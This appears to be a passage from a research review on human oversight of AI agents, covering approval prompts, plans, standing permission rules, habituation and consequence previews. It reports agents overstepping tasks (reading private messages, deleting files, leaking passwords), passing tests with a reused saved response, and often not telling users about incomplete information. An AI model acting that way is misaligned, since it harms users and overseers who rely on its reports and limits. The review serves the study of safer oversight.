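The differences on wrong answers come from a small sample, with 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the flowchart's errors may have been harder to spot. People took longest with the list of requirements and turned to the full log more often when using it (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations), so some of its advantage may come from that extra reading.

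When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart box labelled "find the youth ticket price" would look the same whether the agent had found the price or guessed it, so a tidy outline can reassure people about steps that went wrong. Still, participants who saw only requirements and assumptions often felt lost, because they couldn't tell how the agent had reached its answer.

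On average, participants liked the full log least, but those asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked the full log first, so their preferences did not settle which display to use.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the more successful features in a new design that put the requirements and assumptions next to the log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark meant the agent hadn't found the information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the usual log and four with the new design. Half the answers were wrong, and this time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays.

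Overall accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new design. The published averages imply the counts in this table.

| | Usual log | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence (1–7) when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
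| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new design. Accuracy rose only because they accepted two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected. When they did catch an error, they were about 40 seconds faster, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no real difference.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the usual log, people were 1.4 points less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the correct ones, so a company could have sent low-confidence cases to a second reviewer. With the new design, people were about equally confident in both, so that rule would no longer have worked. The groups were small, and the rise in confidence in missed errors could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

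The ticks are a likely cause, because the researchers marked requirements according to the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green tick. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the statements came from a record independent of the agent and were all correct, and confidence became slightly more accurate. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess at why their results differ. Participants who judged web answers could also look things up, and many did, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

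### When the checks pass

Programmers often rely on an even shorter display, a message that the tests have passed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversaw a coding agent. Each participant had the agent write six short functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

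The code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two, it had a defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions, so passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had usable results. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, and seeing their results halfway through did not change that.

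They were not idle. The researchers traced what people did in each of the 71 tasks.

| Step reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test.)

The largest drop came where people had to decide what to check. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 tasks, participants did only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code.

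The screen showed participants the full code and the requirements, so this result runs against the idea that people approve bad work because an interface hides the details. Participants did not know which requirement the passing checks had left untested. One of them noticed that the supplied example didn't cover a rule about upper and lower case, tested that rule and found that the code failed. A display that listed the untested requirements might have led others to do the same, but the experiment did not include one.

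People who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have exposed the other defects.

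Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and some defects were much harder than others (participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest). Overall, participants were no more likely to fix silent defects that came after a visible failure than those that came before it.

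If attention does fade that fast, rare harm is a serious problem for approval prompts, because a reviewer who sees one harmful action in 500 will almost always reach it after a long run of good ones. Participants did improve during the session, though, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both halves, but recognised defects more often in the second. This could be because they had practised, or because they had learned from their results that some of their earlier code was wrong.

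### Preventing problems and catching them

An interface can also reduce harm by changing how often the agent attempts something harmful. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

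The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected how well they corrected visible ones. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but the people supervising them were not correspondingly better at intervening. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. Interviews and comments suggested that having the controls was not enough, and that people intervened when they recognised that a moment needed their judgement.

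The two effects need separate measures. Suppose an agent proposes 20 harmful actions and the reviewer approves 25% of them, so 5 go ahead. An interface that halves either the number of harmful proposals or the unsafe approval rate would reduce this to 2.5 on average. But if it halves only the number of proposals, the unsafe approval rate stays at 25%, and a study that measured only that rate would find no benefit. The displays that Hossain and colleagues tested could not have changed the number of harmful proposals, because everyone judged a fixed set of requests.

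Supervising an agent can also protect people from mistakes they would make alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on another eight, without being told what the study was about. The websites contained dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervising the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

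### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have compared reviewers who see an agent's harm as a dashboard figure with reviewers who see how the same harm affects people. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether abstraction makes people more permissive.

The statement of consequences in the invoice case doesn't quite test this, because it explains that raw rows would reach the auditor but doesn't mention anyone who would be worse off as a result. The study of permission rules, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used the same descriptions of the agent's actions in every condition and varied only which actions needed approval.

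Research on charts is more relevant in some ways. Designers sometimes draw each person in a dataset as a separate figure, hoping that viewers will feel more compassion than they would for a bar on a graph. *Seeing Identity in Data* (2025) describes the evidence for this as mixed. *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026) explores displays that let viewers zoom in from totals to single people, which could in principle let a reviewer go from "4,120 records" to the 37 customers. But these studies are about empathy and charitable giving, and a person who donates more after seeing individuals might not refuse harmful actions more often.

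*The Policy-People Gap* reports that decision-makers choose policies that would select different applicants from the ones they pick individually, which suggests that the level at which people decide can matter. Similarly, a manager who sets an acceptable failure rate on a dashboard might allow harms she would refuse case by case, or the reverse.

The missing experiment would not be hard to set up with the customer database. One group of reviewers could see "37 of 4,120 records have open refunds; payment details will be deleted". The other could see "37 of these 4,120 customers are waiting for refunds, and the company will lose the details it needs to pay them". Both groups would also need similar-sounding but harmless requests, such as deleting 37 records whose refunds the company has already paid. A third group could see both versions, to test whether adding the people to the figure is enough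 to change their decisions.

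## Approving single actions, whole plans or standing rules

An agent can get approval at several levels. In the customer database example, it could ask before every command, ask once about a plan to find the inactive customers and delete their records, or follow a standing rule that lets it delete such records without asking. The largest set of figures on real approvals suggests that people review less well when they see every command than when they approve at a higher level, although those figures have several possible explanations.

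### Plans and single prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks permission before it runs many commands and can also present a plan for a whole task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans. (Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.)

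Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The 97% approval rate therefore doesn't show that users are careless. Like the 97% that the imaginary reviewers Ana and Ben shared, it doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through.

The gap between 3% and 39% also shrinks when rejections are counted per task, because a task has one plan but many prompts. If users refuse each prompt with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance that they refuse at least one of 16 prompts is:

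1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

A developer whose typical task involves one plan and 16 prompts would therefore object to about as many tasks at either level.

People may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Users see a plan before the agent has done any work, so it is an easy time to ask for a simpler approach or a different library. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans, or how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. Plans also give people more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file edits give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Anthropic's comparison therefore can't separate the effect of approving a larger unit from the effect of reading a fuller description.

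*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, gives some support to the idea that the same person applies different care at different levels. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts.

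People can pay closer attention to a plan and still misjudge it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with simulated assistants on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. People who took part in planning and execution could repair flawed plans and failed steps, and the results improved. But taking part did not align their trust with the assistant's performance, probably because wrong plans often looked plausible. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort, and in some tasks people made the plan worse.

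Approving a plan also doesn't protect against the agent skipping a step, which the coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied often did.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured missed harm directly. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. They worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

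This is much better evidence of poor review than the 97%, because everyone faced an action they should have refused. But the setting may have made testers more lenient than developers are at work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and might reasonably have thought a destructive command in a test environment would hurt nobody. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

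Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the testers' sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are unknown. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, as Claude Code's users do, their d′ would be 0.78 and their c 1.49, close to Ben's 0.62 and 1.59.

The same missing number would help to explain the fall from 17% to 5%. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session, d′ would start at 0.93. If they later refused only about 0.5% of harmless commands, d′ would be unchanged, which would suggest that they had raised their threshold for refusing. If they still refused 3%, d′ would drop to 0.24, little better than guessing, which would suggest that they had stopped reading. Some of the fall could also come from differences between people, since testers who click quickly get through more prompts.

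Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with "auto mode", in which a language model checks each action and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and let through only 6 that testers had refused. Anthropic has a stake in the comparison, and it chose commands whose danger was clear from the command text.

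Auto mode performs worse on less obvious cases. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. Some of those actions were in the set because an employee had refused them, so people catch some dangerous actions in their own work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

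Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, though, so they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Anthropic's comparisons are evidence that people review a long series of commands badly. But because none of them varied what the prompt showed, they can't establish whether the same people would have refused dangerous actions more often if the prompt had described the consequences. The laboratory experiment by Hossain and colleagues did vary the display, but each person made only 12 decisions.

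### Habituation

The decline during a session looks like habituation to repeated prompts. In one experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent looking at a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, since people need less time to reread a familiar message. The drop becomes dangerous when the message looks the same but the action behind it has changed.

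Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied habituation over longer periods. In one experiment, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them security warnings on five consecutive workdays. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered overnight. In another experiment, people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones over three weeks, and heeded them less and less.

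In both experiments, attention and compliance declined less among participants who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), such changes made people heed warnings "20 percent more of the time". Both groups saw the same number of warnings, so general tiredness can't explain the difference, and the repeated appearance itself must have mattered.

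Developers notice this in themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

Public records of code review show a similar trend, even though reviewers can see every changed line. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents during 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

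But the agents improved during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. Yu and colleagues argue that habituation better explains the rise, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of longer queues than slower reading. As with the higher merge rates in the Copilot study, the data don't show how many approved changes were faulty.

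### The low-prevalence effect

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. In one study, players of a luggage-screening game had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

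The low-prevalence effect depends on how rarely the target appears, not on repetition as habituation does. Even if every prompt looked different, a reviewer could still miss the one that matters because such prompts are rare.

Caruso and colleagues tested the usual explanation, a shift in criterion, by combining 62 comparisons between rare targets and targets that appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a difference of 1.80 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The 1.80 estimate may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results.

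Some misses are motor errors. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses disappear if they can correct their last response. Clicking "allow" and noticing the problem half a second later is a different mistake from never noticing it.

The level of approval affects how often a reviewer encounters harm. Suppose one task in 20 contains a single harmful command, and each task takes 50 commands. A reviewer who approves whole plans encounters harm in 5% of decisions, compared with 0.1% (1 in 1,000) for one who approves every command. In the luggage game, players would nearly always find items that appeared at the first rate and mostly miss those that appeared at the second. Approving every command also means seeing 50 similar prompts per task instead of one. More detailed approval can therefore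 increase both habituation and the low-prevalence effect, even though each decision looks easier.

The comparison applies only when the harmful step is visible in the plan. A reviewer who sees only the plan can't catch a step that first becomes apparent when the agent writes the command, or one the agent takes because malicious text on a web page diverted it halfway through.

### Commands that do not reveal their effects

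Even a fresh and attentive reviewer may learn little from reading a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Some describe agents that erased or overwrote files or leaked passwords, while others describe weaknesses that had not yet done any harm.

For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. Similarly, a request to build a program with `cargo build` doesn't show that one of the program's components will read the user's login keys. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asked the agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of shell instructions that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and then searched for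 it.

Small details can also have large effects. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which in many command shells stands for the user's home directory. The agent hadn't marked the character as an ordinary one, so the command deleted the home directory instead. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have needed to know this rule and notice the missing mark.

Like the `DELETE` command in the customer database example, these commands don't show their consequences. That probably doesn't explain most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, though, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

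Zhong and colleagues counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). The researchers think the two problems are connected, because people who face many prompts they can't interpret eventually turn them off. Public reports can't show how often this happens, since people rarely post about a prompt that helped them stop a bad command.

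### Broad rules that developers write

With a standing rule, people decide whether to approve an action before it comes up. In principle, they can think carefully once, without time pressure, and avoid repeating the decision, though the benefit depends on the rules they write.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users, which would mean almost half have a nearly unlimited rule, or only of users with a rule, which would mean about a quarter of all users do.

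Anthropic says that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

A rule that allows every Python command is broad, because a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs. It is easy to mistake for a narrow rule because it names a single program. Developers who write it to stop prompts about running tests also approve those other actions, possibly without thinking of them.

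### Rules set before the work begins

People without software backgrounds make different rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

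One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model automatically allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overstepped. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model checked first | Set own rules |
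|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overstepping actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the share of overstepping actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people with their own rules than among people who judged every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

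Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt, 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically. Every attempt to read private information overstepped the tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, perhaps because they couldn't know in advance whether the agent would need such information.

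It is less clear why the rule-setters approved so much when the agent asked. Those most worried about an action may have chosen "never", which would leave more relaxed people to answer the prompts. That can't explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% includes everything "never" rules blocked. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. They may also have taken a prompt as a sign that their rules were working, and so felt less need to examine the request. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

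Preferences stated in advance were a poor guide to later decisions. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take an action but had set that action's category to "ask". When the agent asked, participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Yan added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which could have made the groups differ. Without them, the gap between the rules group and the action-by-action group was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. A more serious problem is that overstepping a task isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and it was approved by 88% of the first group and by everyone in the third group who saw the prompt. Without that action, the approval rates are still 32% and 61%.

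Action-by-action approval therefore did best in this experiment, although Anthropic's testers did very badly with it. The difference isn't surprising, because Yan's participants saw only 18 plain-language prompts, and 7 of those (39%) described something they might want to refuse, so habituation and rarity had little chance to affect them. If people saw hundreds of prompts a day and almost none were harmful, the ranking could easily reverse.

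The developers and Yan's participants also wrote their rules at different times. Many developers probably write theirs after the prompts have become annoying, and make them broad enough to end the interruptions. Yan's participants wrote theirs before seeing any prompts and left later decisions open. Neither group wrote many rules that would stop a harmful action.

### Bundled choices in cookie pop-ups

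Agents also differ in how many actions they combine into one request. Cookie pop-ups show that this can change how often people agree. In a field experiment, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020, *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*) showed 40 people different pop-ups as they browsed the web. Some pop-ups asked for consent to everything at once, and others let people choose among individual purposes or companies on the first page. Showing these individual choices lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points. Taking the "reject all" option off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 points.

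The list may have reduced consent by showing people the names of companies or purposes they would otherwise have had to look for, and perhaps also by requiring more effort to agree to everything. The experiment showed that people agreed to less, but it couldn't show whether they made better choices. It involved few people and fairly low stakes.

Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that dividing up a decision makes people more permissive. The cookie pop-up shows all the parts of the decision on one screen, whereas Claude Code's permission prompts arrive one after another, often in the middle of other work, so people can't compare them and soon stop looking closely. Someone who would refuse 37 of 4,120 deletions on an itemised list might approve the same 37 if they came up as separate prompts among thousands of harmless ones.

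## Designing approval screens that show consequences

An approval screen can show that 37 of 4,120 customers are waiting for refunds only if software has already checked. Some proposed remedies produce such facts before the reviewer decides, and others try to reserve the reviewer's attention for these facts. Researchers have tested several of the remedies only on language models acting as reviewers, so it is often unclear how much they would help people.

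### Trial runs and previews

The command `make clean && make` deletes old build files and then rebuilds the program. The project's Makefile determines what gets deleted. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects where an agent proposes this command. In one it removes only the build files, and in the other it also removes the source code and its history.

Caper, an approval system for AI agents, runs each command before anyone approves it. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, switches off the network, and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts. An approver then reads a short report of these effects. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. If the approver rejects it, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

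To test Caper, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Only the code inside the tool that the command ran differed, so an approver who read just the prompt could not tell the two tasks apart. TS-Guard, a model that judges the request and the conversation, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the harmless ones, so its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished them, was 0. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones, a d′ of about 3.3.

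Caper's approver was itself a language model. The table shows how the same model did with different evidence.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

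Without a report of the consequences, the model refused most commands out of caution. Seeing the actual consequences made it far more willing to approve harmless commands, so concrete information can make a reviewer both more permissive and more accurate. Predicted consequences didn't help with harmless commands, probably because they left the model unsure.

A weaker model gained less from the report. With it, the model blocked 4.9% of the harmless versions of the dangerous tasks, down from 53.9%, but harm occurred in 33.3% of the dangerous tasks, up from 25.5%. The increase in harm could be due to chance, though a tired person might also find a short, orderly report reassuring.

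Trial runs take little time or money. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the report added about $0.002 per task. The main limit is that some actions can't be rehearsed. Restoring a saved workspace can't undo a sent email or a payment, so Caper cuts off the network. A malicious program could also detect the trial and do its damage later.

When a trial run is impossible, software can try to predict the outcome. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, give the example of an agent booking flights with a one-hour connection. A preview could warn of a 30% risk of delay and offer a later flight for $50 more. They report no experiment, and they warn that language models may invent outcomes or make them sound too optimistic. *Foresee* (2026), a study of generated preview images, recommends showing a possible consequence beside the step that would cause it and labelling it as hypothetical,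 because people may otherwise think it shows a mistake they have already made.

Another approach lets the agent work but keeps its changes separate until the user accepts or discards them, as in YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and YoloFS held the other changes for the user to review. Agents did worse in tests by Wu and colleagues, where 35.3% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, although that figure does not appear to include a final review by a person. Holding back changes can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens files in the home directory.

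### Claims linked to log entries

A trial run covers one command, so it does not show whether an agent changed its method halfway through a long job or overstated its work in the final report. One remedy is to link each claim in the report to the log entries it is based on.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) group log entries into small units, each consisting of a request, the agent's actions and its response. Each unit keeps the identifiers of its original entries. A language model monitor reads the units, picks out decisions the user should check, and cites the entries that support each finding. In one demonstration, an agent's tests of its connection to an outside service passed because the agent had reused a saved response. The monitor found this and reported that nobody had tested the live connection.

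Eight models reviewed 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. They received only what came before the objection. On average, they cited at least one relevant entry in 50.5% of sessions when given the original log and in 56.4% when given the grouped version. All eight models did better with the grouped version, but a user who relied on the links would still have missed the relevant entries in more than four sessions out of ten. Every session contained something to find, so these rates do not measure false alarms.

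Nobody has tested how this method affects human reviewers' decisions. A link helps only if the reviewer opens it and judges what is there. In the earlier study of a web agent, people who had an explanation with linked screenshots still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

### Steps that the user can inspect and change

Pista, the spreadsheet agent from *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, pauses when it is about to change data or formulas, or to make a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question, correct only that step, or start a second version from that point and compare the two.

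Sixteen people each did one financial task with Pista and one with the same agent but without these features. They completed only slightly more of the subtasks with Pista (53% against 50%). They also found slightly more problems per session (2.12 against 1.75), but Pista itself flagged some of these. The clearest gain was in understanding. Participants' explanations of what the agent had done and why contained an average of 4.38 relevant points with Pista and 2.94 without it.

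Participants also trusted Pista more and felt more in control. That is good only if the trust is deserved. One participant said that trusting it meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and only 6 of the 16 used the feature that shows formulas and data ranges. The experiment included no planted harmful actions, so it can't show whether working in steps lowers the unsafe approval rate.

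More pauses may not help. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants found very small steps long-winded and disruptive, and large steps hard to check. They were also overwhelmed when the screen highlighted every changed cell. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, checking the formula is easier than checking the cells. A rule that selects 4,120 customers is likewise easier to check than the list of customers, but even a correct rule can include 37 people it shouldn't, so a reviewer needs to see both the rule and its exceptions.

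### Judging before seeing the recommendation

People who see a machine's answer first tend to stay close to it, so some designs have them record their own answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, which made people wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants tried to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people preferred the less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them.

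A later experiment suggests that some of the benefit may come from people becoming less willing to agree with the AI overall. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not slow them down, but it may have made them more attached to that answer.

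Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend the same approach for overseeing agents, partly because the recorded answers let a company check its reviewers' judgement later. The approach is harder to apply to an approval prompt than to an X-ray, because the reviewer has nothing to judge until the agent proposes an action. A company could instead ask the reviewer beforehand which customers the agent must not delete. That might remind the reviewer of the refunds, but in the experiment on permission rules, people who set rules in advance later approved more actions that overstepped.

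### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

People who see fewer prompts should tire of them less, so many designers want agents to ask only before irreversible or far-reaching actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that works this way. Its agents can read freely and edit files in the user's project. They must ask before starting a computing job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a changed settings file could give an agent more permissions.

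Deciding what counts as reversible is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a full undo:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state completely.
- The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A backup of the customer database meets only the first condition if the reviewer has to ask another department to restore it. Restoring a backup can also do harm. In the researchers' file experiments, going back to a saved copy erased legitimate edits made after it was saved.

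Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for actions least likely to be reversible, such as sending content to outsiders. By default, their software asks a person about actions in the top three classes. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, the new rating matched the original for only 75 and was higher for 67. The new ratings depended heavily on whether the reviewer counted the possibility that an outsider had noticed the change.

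Across 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In 29 successful attacks, the system would have stopped the harmful action every time, and the simpler rule would have stopped it 18 times. The system would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. These were recordings of one model's work, so they can't show how people would have answered the prompts or what the agent would have done next.

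Agents may also be more willing to act on incomplete information when an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that had seen only some of the available records and so could have picked the wrong one. In one version of the test, 4 of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action could be undone. In another, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the cases where they did.

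An undo button doesn't help users who don't know that anything went wrong. In the public reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, where it was known when users noticed the harm, 10% noticed only later and 8% hadn't noticed at all. If nobody noticed the deletion of the 37 refund records until the customers complained, a 48-hour undo window would probably have closed.

### The case for keeping some abstraction

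Reviewers don't have time to read everything an agent does. The coding sessions that Sun and colleagues studied averaged about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 40,000 words. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults reading English prose, one session would take almost three hours, and logs are harder to read than prose.

Caper's raw recordings have the same problem. The median recording for one command was 62.5 kilobytes, which would take about 43 minutes to read if it were ordinary text. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, which takes about 40 seconds. The report is also an abstraction, but without it nobody would look at the effects. Its usefulness depends heavily on what it keeps. When the researchers removed the part showing how the contents of files had changed, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7% of the dangerous tasks.

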